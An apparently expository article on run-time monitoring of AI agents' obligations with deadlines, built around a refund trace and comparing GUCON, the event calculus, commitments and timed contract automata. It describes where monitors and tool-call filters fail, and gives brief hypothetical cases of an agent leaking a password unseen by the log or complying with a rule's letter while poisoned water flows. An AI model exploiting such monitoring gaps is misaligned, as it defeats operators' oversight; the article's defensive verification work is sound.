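# Run-time checking of whether AI agents meet obligations with deadlines and data conditions

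## What a run-time monitor checks, and a refund case to follow

Run-time verification is a branch of computer science that checks what a system does against a precise statement of what it should do, either while the system runs or afterwards from a log. A program called a monitor does the checking. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace is the sequence of the system's actions or states so far, and the verdict, in the simplest case, is yes or no. Researchers have applied monitors to many kinds of systems, including robots and business processes, and since late 2025 several groups have applied them to AI agents.

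An agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Most of the agents discussed here are large language models (LLMs) with tools. The model receives a list of functions, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends money, and uses a function by writing a tool call, which consists of the function's name and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. This repeats until the task is finished. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, explain that this interface is the natural place to monitor an agent because the model's reasoning has outside effects only through tool calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, likewise monitor only messages, tool calls and tool results, not the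 model's internal reasoning. A robot fits the same description, with movements and sensor readings in place of calls and results. The operator is whoever deploys the agent and specifies what it must do.

Each entry in the trace is an event, one recorded action or observation, ideally with a time and the relevant data. Someone has to decide which happenings count as events, and the monitor can check only what the trace records. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine a log that covers only the reading and sending of email, and an agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. The agent has kept the rule about replies, and a monitor would miss the leak because the log doesn't record leaks as events.

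Many rules that operators write are prohibitions (never spend more than this, never delete that). An obligation instead requires the agent to do something once a trigger has occurred, usually before a deadline. The agent discharges the obligation by acting in time, so doing nothing will break it, even though inaction complies with most prohibitions.

### The refund rule and its trace

Suppose an online shop has an agent that pays refunds after human supervisors approve them. Under the shop's rule, once a supervisor approves refund *r* of amount *a* for customer *c*, the agent must pay exactly *a* to *c* within 48 hours. Each approval has its own values for *r*, *a* and *c*, and creates a separate obligation with its own deadline. "Exactly *a*" means the full amount in a single payment, not in instalments.

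Here is everything the log holds over some fifty hours.

| Hour | Event | Refund | Customer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval | R17 | Ana | 80 euros |
| 10 | approval | R18 | Ben | 80 euros |
| 20 | payment | R18 | Ben | 80 euros |
| 47 | payment | R17 | Ana | 60 euros |
| 50 | payment | R17 | Ana | 80 euros |

The agent had until hour 58 to pay Ben and did so at hour 20, so it met R18. It had until hour 48 to pay Ana, but it missed R17 because its payment at hour 47 was 20 euros short and its correct payment, at hour 50, was two hours late.

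A person can work this out at a glance. It is less obvious how much of the log a program must use to get the same answer. Take a checker that ignores names and amounts and simply asks whether a payment follows every approval within 48 hours. It accepts the whole trace. Ben's payment at hour 20 comes after both approvals and within 48 hours of each, so it answers for Ana's refund as well as for his own. Comparing the amounts doesn't help, since both refunds happen to be for 80 euros. Other half-measures fail on other payments:

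| What the checker compares | Payment it takes as settling R17 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour limit only | Ben's 80 euros, hour 20 | accepts |
| 48-hour limit and amount | Ben's 80 euros, hour 20 | accepts |
| 48-hour limit and customer | Ana's 60 euros, hour 47 | accepts |
| Customer and amount, no time limit | Ana's 80 euros, hour 50 | accepts |
| Customer, amount and 48-hour limit | none | reports R17 as missed |

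The refund number is also needed, though this trace is too short to show why. If Ana were owed two refunds of 80 euros, a monitor that didn't check the number could count one payment as fulfilling both.

Kekatos and colleagues replay recorded agent runs through a monitor. At the most generic level of checking, they keep only the type of each action and the run number. In one of their examples, an agent searches a database, reads, asks for confirmation of a deletion and deletes. The monitor raises no alarm because an approval precedes the deletion. At that level, however, the monitor would also accept an approval to delete one record as approval to delete another in the same run. To prevent this, Kekatos and colleagues bind the approval to the particular object and to a window of time. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) point out in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*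 that the logics behind many existing monitors treat statements as simply true or false and cannot express conditions on structured data. Logics that can, such as metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), need more elaborate machinery.

Time causes a different difficulty, because none of the five events is itself the violation. The supervisor gave the two approvals, and Ben's payment is fine. The 60 euros at hour 47 fall short, but the agent still has an hour to send the full 80. At hour 50 the agent pays the right sum to the right person. The violation occurs at hour 48, when the log has no entry. A program can detect it only by keeping track of the approval from hour 0 and checking it against the clock. It also needs to know when events happened as well as their order. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes the qualitative notion of time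 that an ordered trace provides from the quantitative distance between events. Without the hours, Ana's late payment would look prompt.

Ana also receives 140 euros on a refund of 80. This doesn't violate the rule, which requires a payment but forbids nothing, so an operator who wants to rule out overpayment must add a prohibition. The payment at hour 50 would then be a violation at a specific point in the log, but only because of the payment three hours earlier.

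### Testing, model checking and call-by-call filters

The shop could also test its agent before deployment by staging some refunds, feeding in the approvals and comparing the payments with the expected ones. Testing finds bugs and is still worth doing, but passing every test doesn't show whether the agent later paid Ana. Leucker and Schallhart treat monitoring as closely related to testing, with inputs that come from the real world, and they remark that a monitor left in the finished system amounts to "testing forever".

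There is more reason than usual to keep checking agents after testing ends. An LLM agent's "program", as Barke and Murali put it, is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, and the agent may rewrite some of these as it runs, so the agent that later acts may differ from the one that was tested. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adds that evaluation before deployment cannot by itself capture behaviour that keeps evolving over long horizons.

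Model checking is more ambitious than testing. It starts from a mathematical model of the system and establishes whether *every* run of that model keeps the rule, including runs that have never happened. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of all traces that satisfy a rule φ, L(M) for the set of all traces the model M can produce, and w for the one trace in the log. Then the two questions are:

- model checking: is L(M) ⊆ ⟦φ⟧?
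- monitoring: is w ∈ ⟦φ⟧?

The membership question is usually much easier than the inclusion question. When finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of states) represent the sets, every known algorithm for inclusion takes exponential time in the worst case, while membership has fast algorithms. Leucker and Schallhart note that inclusion is PSPACE-complete and membership is NLOGSPACE-complete.

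For an LLM agent, though, the main obstacle to model checking is less the computation required than the lack of a formal model M, which an operator who rents an LLM from a vendor doesn't have. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, reserves the term "black box" for systems that have no reliable model and that an observer can study only through their executions. Gianola and colleagues likewise start from autonomous agents whose internal specification is unknown or inaccessible. A monitor needs no model because it checks only what the agent actually does, rather than everything it might do.

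A run-time monitor checks only the runs it observes, so a clean trace this week doesn't prove that the agent will meet its obligations next week. It is still worth examining the set-up in advance. Barke and Murali give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds, although none of its tools can show whether the customer has returned the goods. An analyst or a program can find that gap before the agent handles any orders, so there is no good reason to wait for it to show up in a trace.

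Operators most often check live agents with filters, or guardrails, which inspect each tool call just before it takes effect. According to Kekatos and colleagues, typical rules block transfers above some amount, limit the agent to a list of permitted tools, or require a prompt to the user before any deletion. A filter that blocks payments above 100 euros would correctly allow all three payments in the refund trace, because each call is acceptable on its own.

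A filter that keeps a record of earlier events can do considerably more. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rejects a call if the agent has not first called the authentication tool that the rules require. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for packaged agent skills, has a policy language that can express such conditions on order and history, which rules about a single request cannot. Barke and Murali sketch a monitor that blocks a refund because the goods have not been returned. Kekatos and colleagues concede that some ordinary guardrails also keep state, and that enough custom code can encode a check on a finite history. They object that each application then has its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

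Even a filter with a perfect memory can't fully handle R17, because it runs only when the agent proposes a call. Ana's refund went wrong because the agent did not make a call, so at hour 48 the filter had nothing to inspect. When the agent proposes the payment at hour 50, the filter can only let it through late or block it, which would leave Ana even worse off. Xiao and colleagues note a version of this limit in FORGE, a system for policing groups of agents. Its policies can require that something happened earlier, but not that something happen later.

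The word "obligation" can refer to either a precondition or a duty to act by a deadline. Barke and Murali use it for a precondition, the check on returned goods that the agent must make before issuing a refund. An agent that never issues refunds would never violate that precondition, but it would break the shop's 48-hour rule after every approval.

### Two lines of research

Two groups of researchers arrived at this problem separately. One studied multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners have to deal with each other. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms* (2018), date this interest to the early 1990s. Jennings argued in 1993 that commitments and conventions are the foundation of coordination between agents, and Shoham and Tennenholtz published an early and influential study of social norms for agents in 1995. In this literature, a norm is an expected behaviour.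 *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* uses norms to specify what agents must, may and must not do, and proposes an architecture for recognising whether agents comply, so that those that don't can be penalised. These researchers assumed that agents would sometimes break the rules, because nobody could look inside another owner's agent or prevent everything it might do wrong. They also developed a rich vocabulary for describing who owes what to whom.

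The other group came from software engineering, specifically model checking. Its members wanted something lighter than a proof about every run, and adopted temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, from which a program can generate a monitor automatically. Bartocci and colleagues date the field as a self-named community to a 2001 workshop that became an annual conference in 2010. These researchers treated a violation as a software fault. They mainly contributed precision, through exact definitions of when a trace is enough to decide a question and monitors with proofs that their verdicts are right.

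The two lines of research overlap because a trace can satisfy or violate a norm as well as a correctness property. Dastani and colleagues describe a body of work that checks norms with tools made for checking correctness properties. Leucker and Schallhart had already observed in 2008 that people were starting to see software services as autonomous agents acting under contracts, and that analysing such systems before they run is nearly impossible.

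For a long time, this mostly concerned specialists. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has little chance to miss a 48-hour deadline. But companies now often delegate business tasks and processes to agents, as Gianola and colleagues note, and this work creates many obligations that fall due later. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The agent complies whether it pays at once or months later, so whoever checks it has to keep track of each invoice until it is paid. In their experiments, language models given the log to check became markedly less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The refund trace has only five events, but a busy shop's log might contain several hundred for the same fifty hours, with Ana's approval near the top.

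## When an obligation begins, is met, is missed or lapses

A monitor tracks the obligation from each approved refund separately. The obligation to pay Ana's refund begins at hour 0, when the approval (the trigger) enters the log. It is then pending, meaning the agent still has time to pay. The agent meets the obligation by paying in full and on time, and otherwise violates it. The supervisor could also cancel the obligation by withdrawing the approval, for example at hour 30, and the agent would then have neither met nor violated it.

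An obligation can also expire, which literally means only that its time has run out. The obligation to pay Ben expires at hour 58, even though the agent paid him at hour 20. Researchers have defined these everyday terms so that a program can apply them, but their definitions give different results in Ana's case.

### Three ways of keeping the books

GUCON is a framework for usage control, which concerns what people may and must do with data once they have it, such as deleting it within five years. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using RDF 1.2*, by Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, adds start times and deadlines to GUCON's obligations. In its main example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. A program called the Obligation State Manager takes the hospital's records, the rules and a time *t*. It uses only events up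 to *t*, finds each set of values that satisfies a rule's condition, and assigns each resulting obligation one or more states.

| State at time *t* | Requirement, besides the rule's condition |
|---|---|
| active | start ≤ *t* ≤ deadline |
| not satisfied | active, and no performance on record |
| fulfilled | a performance on record between start and deadline |
| expired | *t* > deadline |
| violated | *t* > deadline, and no performance on record |

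The states overlap by design. For example, when the patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30, the next day's report lists the duty as both fulfilled and expired. No state covers cancellation. An operator could add "and nobody has withdrawn the approval" to the condition, but all five states require the condition to hold, so a withdrawn refund would disappear from the report as if nobody had ever approved it.

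The last row of the table has the odd consequence that paying R17 late removes the violation. Suppose the required action is "pay R17 in full", so the 60 euros don't count. At hour 49 the obligation is violated. At hour 50 the log gains a full payment, and the violation disappears because its definition requires that there be no such payment at all. The obligation is then expired but not fulfilled, since the payment came too late. Akaichi and colleagues consider a record compliant when it contains no violated obligations, so the shop would be in breach at hour 49 and compliant at hour 50.

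Their algorithm doesn't follow the definition here. It treats a performance after the deadline as a violation, which is surely what a shop would want. The same mismatch appears in the earlier *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025), which contains the same definition and algorithm. The ten test cases in the later version include no late or early action, so they couldn't have exposed it. As printed, the algorithm also never reaches the line that marks an obligation as fulfilled, but the prototype's sample report contains fulfilled obligations, so the running program presumably differs. In speed trials on synthetic medical records, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules and the size of the record.

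A driver who enters Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, use this rule to show a different approach, in which whoever writes a norm spells out the events that lead to fulfilment and those that lead to violation. Each norm becomes three if-then rules:

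1. When the trigger occurs, compute the deadline and create a record of who owes what.
2. When a matching action occurs before the deadline, mark that record as fulfilled.
3. When the deadline arrives and the record isn't yet fulfilled, mark it as violated.

For R17, the third rule fires at hour 48. The payment at hour 50 doesn't change that, because the second rule applies only to payments made before the deadline.

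The third rule has to be separate from the rest of the system's reasoning. Fornara and colleagues describe events in OWL, a standard language for facts and categories, and reasoning in OWL allows for incomplete records. A log without a payment to Ana therefore doesn't imply in OWL that nobody paid her. The if-then rules make that inference possible, and without it no monitor could report a missed deadline.

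This framework treats cancellation as an exception, a separate rule that blocks part of a norm without rewriting it. One kind of exception prevents the duty from arising, as when ambulances enter Milan without paying. Another depends on who performs the regulated action. For example, teachers may borrow new DVDs that libraries can't yet lend to others. A third kind suspends the norm when an unrelated event occurs, such as a fire that allows a person in quarantine to leave the house. Withdrawing an approval would be an exception of this third kind, because it is a different event from approving or paying.

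Commitments, the older notion from multi-agent systems, also specify the person to whom the agent owes the duty. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) uses C(*X*, *Y*, *P*) to mean that debtor *X* owes it to creditor *Y* to bring about *P*. A conditional commitment CC(*X*, *Y*, *Q*, *P*) becomes C(*X*, *Y*, *P*) once *Q* comes about. The shop's rule is a conditional commitment from the agent to each customer, where *Q* is the approval and *P* is the payment. Naming the creditor matters when someone wants to change the arrangement. In some models, only the current creditor may assign a commitment to someone else, so Ana could redirect her refund to her sister but Ben could not.

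Authors differ over which states a commitment can have, but a commitment is in only one state at a time, and events move it from one to another. A commitment monitor therefore cannot mark Ben's refund as both fulfilled and expired, although a GUCON report can.

### Tracking R17 with the event calculus

Chesani and colleagues attribute the limited practical use of commitments partly to formalisms that treat a commitment as a statement without data or dates. In their example of a car-rental contract, the fee depends on the category of car and the number of days, and the deadline depends on when the customer signs, so neither can be fixed in advance. To handle this, they use the event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986.

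The calculus works with facts that change over time, called fluents. Events start and end them, and one general principle covers the time in between:

> A fluent holds at time *t* if some earlier event started it and no event has ended it since.

The modeller only has to list which events start and end which fluents. For refunds, four rules are enough:

- approve(*r*, *c*, *a*) at time *t* starts pending(*r*, *c*, *a*, *t* + 48).
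- pay(*r*, *c*, *a*) at time *t* ends pending(*r*, *c*, *a*, *d*) and starts met(*r*), provided the pending fluent holds and *t* < *d*.
- tick at time *t* ends pending(*r*, *c*, *a*, *d*) and starts missed(*r*), provided the pending fluent holds and *t* ≥ *d*.
- withdraw(*r*) ends pending(*r*, *c*, *a*, *d*) and starts cancelled(*r*), provided the pending fluent holds.

The tick is an artificial event from a clock. At hour 0 the first rule starts pending(R17, Ana, 80, 48), and at hour 10 it starts pending(R18, Ben, 80, 58). Ben's payment at hour 20 matches every value in the second fluent, so it ends that fluent and starts met(R18). Ana's payment of 60 euros at hour 47 changes nothing, because the amount in her pending fluent is 80. The tick at hour 48 starts missed(R17). When the full 80 euros arrive at hour 50, no pending fluent is left to end, so missed(R17) continues.

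Under these rules, a payment at exactly hour 48 is late, but under GUCON's "≤" it would be on time. Someone has to decide which applies, preferably before a dispute arises.

Chesani and colleagues use the reactive event calculus, an implementation of the event calculus that suits monitoring because it processes events as they occur and keeps the state of each commitment up to date. It also records when each fluent begins and ends, so an operator can look up what the agent owed at hour 30 or how long Ben waited.

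### Achieving, maintaining, forbidding and permitting

The refund rule requires the agent to make something happen at some point before a deadline. Other duties require something to stay true throughout a period. Chesani and colleagues call these achievement and maintenance properties. Their examples are a researcher who must submit a paper by the conference deadline and one who must stay beside a poster for the whole session. For a period from *s* to *d*:

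- achieve *P*: *P* holds at **some** time *t* with *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *d*
- maintain *P*: *P* holds at **every** time *t* with *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *d*

If the shop also had to keep at least 80 euros in its refund account until it paid Ana, that would be a maintenance duty. The shop would break it if the balance fell below 80 euros at any point before the payment, even if the balance later recovered.

When writing an obligation, it is easy to confuse a duty to act before a deadline with a duty to keep a condition true until then. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a disaster-response agent that must stop water distribution for two time units once it detects poison. This sounds like a duty to keep the water off, but in the formal version the agent complies if it begins the action "stop water" less than two units after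 the detection. An agent could let poisoned water flow for most of that time and still comply.

Fornara and colleagues don't treat a prohibition as an obligation not to act, although prohibitions resemble maintenance duties in that "don't do *A* until *d*" seems to mean "keep *A* from happening until *d*". Their reason is that an obligation can be fulfilled by a single act, whereas refraining once doesn't fulfil a prohibition. Their example is a rule that Italian libraries can't lend a DVD in its first two years. One such prohibition covers every library user and can be violated any number of times, while R17 can be missed only once.

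Permissions are harder to monitor because the permitted party can choose whether to use them. Fornara and colleagues treat a permission only as an exception to a prohibition, and an exemption as an exception to an obligation, so neither can itself be violated. Permissions have more force in timed contract automata, which Chircop, Pace and Schneider introduced in *An Automata-Based Formalism for Normative Documents with Real-Time*. Each state of these machines carries a set of norms, and events and clock readings move the machine between states. In *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata*, Azzopardi and Pace (2024) set out a version whose log can contain attempted actions as well as completed ones. In this version, a permission is violated if an action is attempted within the permitted period but not completed, and whoever blocked the action is at fault. For example, if an agent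 has permission to pay refunds and the payment system rejects the attempt, the violation is attributed to a party other than the agent.

### Shared, early and unfinished payments

Suppose a supervisor approves two refunds of 80 euros for Ana, R17 and R19, and the agent makes only one payment of 80 euros. Shams and colleagues create a separate instance of a norm for each trigger, with its own deadline, but one action within both periods satisfies both instances. Ana's single payment, if made within both periods, would therefore wrongly count as both refunds. The rule does suit some duties. Their example agent must block the main road within five time units of detecting an earthquake, and one roadblock is enough after two earthquakes in quick succession. Azzopardi and Pace hold the norms in force as a set, so a second norm with the same party, action and time condition is not a separate item.

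Fornara and colleagues avoid the problem in the Milan rule by requiring each payment to give the specific entry as its reason, so a driver who enters twice owes two payments. The shop can use the refund number to tell refunds apart in the same way, provided the payment tool records it. If the tool records only customer and amount, the monitor can pair payments with refunds one to one, perhaps oldest first. It will then count the debts correctly, but may put the wrong refund number on the one still open.

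It also matters who pays. If a human colleague sends Ana her money at hour 40, the shop has presumably met its obligation, but the agent may not have. In the rental contract, the customer owes the fee but anyone may pay it for her. The Milan rule also allows this, because it has separate variables for the vehicle's owner and the payer. A timed contract automaton ties the obligation to a named party, so the colleague's payment would not discharge the agent's obligation.

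The frameworks also treat early payments differently. Suppose the agent sends Ana 80 euros an hour before the supervisor approves R17, and nothing afterwards. Under the event-calculus rules, there is no pending fluent for the payment to end. The approval then starts one, and at hour 48 the agent has missed the obligation. Shams and colleagues would also find a violation, because an action counts only from the trigger onwards. Under GUCON the obligation is neither violated nor fulfilled, because the payment is on record but falls outside the window. A shop would hardly want the agent to pay Ana twice, but it also has reason to object to a payment without approval. The cleanest solution is to let early payments discharge the obligation and add a separate prohibition on paying before approval. GUCON allows early payments to count, since an author can leave an obligation's start time open.

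So far every payment has been instantaneous, but a bank transfer or a roadblock takes time. The earthquake rule shows the difference. In the example of Shams and colleagues, the agent finishes detecting the earthquake at time 2, so its deadline is time 7. They give two definitions of compliance:

- the agent starts blocking the road at or after time 2 and before time 7
- the agent both starts and finishes within that period

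If the work takes four units and the agent starts at time 5, it finishes at time 9, which complies with the first definition and violates the second. Shams and colleagues choose the second here because the road is blocked only when the work ends. By the same reasoning, a transfer that leaves the shop at hour 47 and reaches Ana at hour 60 should count as late if the rule exists to get customers their money, but on time if it exists to make the agent act promptly. The timestamp that the payment tool returns may determine which definition a monitor enforces, without anyone having chosen it deliberately.

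### After the deadline

At hour 49 Ana still doesn't have her 80 euros. Whether the agent still owes her the money is separate from whether it broke the rule, so a single state can't represent both. Akaichi and colleagues define an expired obligation as one that is no longer enforceable. Read literally, this definition would release the agent from paying Ana as soon as it missed the deadline.

The event calculus can express both facts with one more fluent, owed(*r*, *c*, *a*). An approval also starts this fluent, and a matching payment ends it, whenever it comes. The three fluents for R17 then run as follows.

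| Fluent | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| pending(R17, Ana, 80, 48) | hour 0 | hour 48 |
| missed(R17) | hour 48 | never |
| owed(R17, Ana, 80) | hour 0 | hour 50 |

The agent missed the deadline for good, and it settled the debt two hours later.

Contracts often specify a second duty that applies if the first is missed. For example, a car rental agency has two days to replace a broken-down car, and if it takes longer, it owes the customer 20 dollars for each day of delay, payable within 30 days of the end of the rental. The original duty survives the missed deadline, and the amount of compensation isn't known until the agency delivers a car. Chesani and colleagues observe that existing commitment models could not represent a commitment with a value that is not yet known.

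Treating a missed deadline as a separate event that triggers the fallback keeps a record of the miss even if the fallback is met. If the duty and its fallback are instead written as alternatives, such as replacing the car in two days or paying for the delay, a monitor would report compliance either way. An agency that was late every time but always paid would then have no recorded violations.

The wording of a fallback can also change what a payment achieves. If the shop must respond to a late refund by paying the refund plus 5 euros within 24 hours of the missed deadline, missing Ana's deadline at hour 48 creates a duty to pay her exactly 85 euros by hour 72. Paying her 80 euros at hour 50 doesn't discharge that duty. If instead the original debt survives and the shop owes a separate 5 euros, the same payment settles the debt and leaves only the surcharge pending.

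An agent can miss an obligation through no fault of its own. Suppose the agent sends Ana the correct 80 euros at hour 46 and the bank rejects the transfer. Azzopardi and Pace define an attempt as a different event from the completed action, so the attempt does not discharge the obligation, and the agent misses R17. If the shop has also given the agent permission to pay, the same rejection violates that permission, and some of the blame recorded in the log falls on a party other than the agent. Fornara and colleagues could treat a bank outage, like the burning house, as an event that suppresses the violation. The exception would need careful limits, because an agent that made a single malformed call at hour 47 and gave up has also attempted to pay. An excuse should cover only the violation, since Ana is still owed her money.

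### Choices that change the verdict on R17

*On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2021) lists duration, superposition, conflicts, attempts, discharge and complexity as issues that arise once norms have time limits, and argues that they force choices about what the norms mean. Timed contract automata make some of those choices explicit, because anyone writing one must state how long each norm lasts and which clock it uses.

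A persistent norm stays in force after the automaton leaves the state that introduced it, whereas an ephemeral norm disappears on exit. For example, an automaton might have one state for a single open refund and another for two. Approving Ana's refund moves it into the first state, and approving Ben's at hour 10 moves it into the second. If the duty to pay Ana is ephemeral, it lapses at hour 10 and the agent can never miss it. This suits a duty such as "answer the customer while the chat is open", but it is wrong for a debt.

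Using a single clock for both refunds, restarted at every approval, would also give wrong results. Ben's approval would restart the clock and move Ana's deadline to hour 58. At hour 50 the clock would read 40, so Ana's late payment would appear to be on time. A steady stream of approvals could postpone her deadline indefinitely. Each open refund therefore needs its own clock or, as in the event-calculus rules, its own stored deadline.

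On the refund trace, these and the earlier choices give the following results. R18 comes out as met in every row.

| Issue | Choice | R17 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | the duty persists, with its own clock | missed |
| Duration | the duty is ephemeral | lapses at hour 10 |
| Superposition | all refunds share a clock that restarts | met at hour 50 |
| Superposition | one 80-euro payment discharges every open 80-euro duty | met at hour 20 |
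| Discharge | a late payment ends the debt but not the violation | missed, settled at hour 50 |
| Discharge | a late payment removes the violation, as in GUCON's definition | violated until hour 50, then only expired |
| Attempts | an attempt excuses, and the 60 euros count as one | excused |

A conflict requires a second norm, such as a ban on overpaying any refund. For the hour after Ana's 60 euros arrive, the agent is then both obliged to pay exactly 80 euros and forbidden to do so, so it cannot meet R17 without breaking the ban. Azzopardi and Pace count any moment at which a party is both obliged and forbidden to perform the same action as a conflict, even if the party could escape by waiting for the ban to end. Shams and colleagues keep the conflict and attach a penalty to each norm, so that the agent can plan to break the one with the smaller penalty. Under either approach, the verdict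 on R17 is still a miss.

Azzopardi and Pace also offer a method for finding conflicts before a system runs. It rewrites persistent norms as ephemeral ones, and the rewritten automaton can grow exponentially with the number of norms in force together. Thirty open duties to perform the same action, each with a different time condition, could give about a billion combinations in the worst case. Following one log at run time takes far less computation, because the monitor tracks only the combination that has actually arisen.

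The choice of events affects when a monitor reports a missed deadline. For brevity, Azzopardi and Pace leave timeouts out of their 2024 definitions, so the automaton checks a deadline only when the next event arrives. In the refund trace, the next event after hour 48 is Ana's late refund, so the automaton reports the violation at hour 50. If the agent had never paid her and no other event had occurred, the automaton would have reported nothing.

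## When the events so far settle the verdict

At hour 47, the log of Ana's refund contains an approval and a payment that is 20 euros short. Whether the agent meets R17 depends on what it does in the next hour. A monitor that runs alongside an agent has only the events so far, called a prefix, but the rule it checks covers the whole run.

The usual solution is to consider every way in which the run could continue. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, define the verdict from the log so far and the present time, which may be later than the last event:

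- The rule is kept if every continuation satisfies it.
- The rule is violated if every continuation violates it.
- The verdict is unsettled if some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it.

"Every continuation" includes sequences of events that the agent would never produce. A monitor given some information about the system can exclude these and sometimes reach a verdict sooner. In an example from Bollig, a system produces either one error or one harmless event *r*, never both, so a monitor given this information can report the obligation "no error ever" as kept as soon as it reads *r*.

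The verdict for R17 is unsettled at hour 0, because the agent may or may not pay in time. It is still unsettled after the 60 euros at hour 47, since a full payment within the next hour would satisfy the rule. By hour 50 the deadline has passed, so every continuation violates the rule, and the payment that arrives then doesn't change this. Ben's payment at hour 20 settles R18 as kept. Both verdicts are final, unlike GUCON's "violated" state, because adding events to the log can only remove possible continuations.

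As Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, "unsettled" marks the absence of an answer, rather than a third kind of truth alongside true and false. A monitor therefore can't always work out the verdict on a combined rule from the verdicts on its parts. Suppose one manager tells the agent to pay every approved refund within 48 hours, and another forbids it to pay any refund until 60 hours after the approval. At hour 0 each rule is unsettled for R17, because the agent could still keep either one. But it can't keep both, so the combined rule is already violated. Two unsettled rules that don't clash, however, usually combine into a rule that is also unsettled.

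### Currently satisfied and currently violated

"Unsettled" covers situations that an operator would want to tell apart. R17 is unsettled at hour 47, with Ana still unpaid. The shop's general rule is also unsettled when the agent has paid every refund, because another approval may come tomorrow. A four-valued refinement splits "unsettled" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", depending on what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. It renames the two final verdicts "permanently satisfied" and "permanently violated".

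| Hour | Latest event for R17 | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval of 80 euros | unsettled | currently violated |
| 47 | payment of 60 euros | unsettled | currently violated |
| 50 | payment of 80 euros | violated | permanently violated |

At hour 0, when the agent has two days left, "currently violated" means only that a payment is outstanding. If the agent had paid Ana in full at hour 47, the general rule would have become currently satisfied, and the next approval would have made it currently violated again. An alarm set on "currently violated" will therefore go off at every approval, so the verdict is more useful for listing open work.

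A program can compute the three-valued verdict by formula progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, if the rule requires the agent to eventually pay R17, Ben's payment leaves it unchanged, while a full payment to Ana turns it into "true", and the monitor then reports the rule as kept. Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided the program detects every requirement that has become certain or impossible.

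Recognising every case in which the events so far settle the verdict can take a lot of computation, so a practical tool may use quicker simplifications that miss some cases. Its verdicts are still correct, but sometimes late. For example, "the next event is a payment, or the next event is not a payment" must be true whatever happens, but a simple program detects this only after the next event.

### Why "eventually" is not enough

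Suppose the shop drops the deadline and requires only that every approval is eventually followed by payment of that refund. Suppose also that the shop never closes, so the run has no end. No log, however long, can then settle the rule:

1. A monitor may report a violation only if every continuation violates the rule.
2. The log so far is finite, so it contains a finite number of unpaid approvals.
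3. In some continuation the agent pays all of them and no further approvals arrive. This continuation satisfies the rule, so the monitor can't report a violation.
4. A monitor may report the rule as kept only if every continuation satisfies it.
5. In some continuation a new approval arrives and the agent never pays it, so the monitor can't report the rule as kept either.

This holds even if Ana has been waiting for ten years. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, with requests and grants in place of approvals and payments, as its opening example of a rule that no monitor can check.

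Adding "within 48 hours" removes the third premise. Once hour 48 has passed without a full payment to Ana, no later event can undo the violation, so the monitor can detect every miss. The time limit doesn't remove the fifth premise, because the agent may still fail to pay a refund approved tomorrow. After a thousand punctual refunds, a monitor can report that the agent met each of those thousand obligations, but it still can't give a verdict on the general rule.

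Computer scientists classify rules by what a finite prefix of events can establish. In the standard definitions, which Amjad and colleagues set out, a rule is a safety property if every violation is evident from some finite prefix, and a liveness property if every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies the rule. Their less familiar counterparts are guarantee properties, where every satisfaction is evident from some finite prefix, and morbidity properties, where every finite prefix has a continuation that violates the rule.

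| Rule | Class | Can a log show a violation? | Can a log show that the rule is kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually pays every approved refund | liveness, morbidity | no | no |
| The agent eventually pays R17 | liveness, guarantee | no | yes |
| The agent pays every approved refund within 48 hours | safety, morbidity | yes | no |
| The agent pays R17 within 48 hours of approval | safety, guarantee | yes | yes |

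People often summarise safety as "nothing bad happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens". A payment duty with a deadline is a safety property, even though it sounds like liveness, because the deadline defines the bad thing as reaching hour 48 without a payment.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "never overpay, and eventually pay" combines a safety part, "never overpay", which a monitor can enforce or report on, with a liveness part, "eventually pay", which a monitor can never report as violated. The rule that every approval is eventually followed by payment has no useful safety part, so an operator who wants to catch violations has to add a time limit.

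An operator who needs a definite "yes" can ask about a closed period instead. "The agent pays every refund approved in October within 48 hours" has a final answer by the end of 2 November. Amara and colleagues give an abstract version, in which every *b* between times 1 and 3 must be followed by a *c* 2 to 5 time units later. A monitor can determine whether that rule was met or broken no later than five time units after the last relevant *b*.

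### Runs that end

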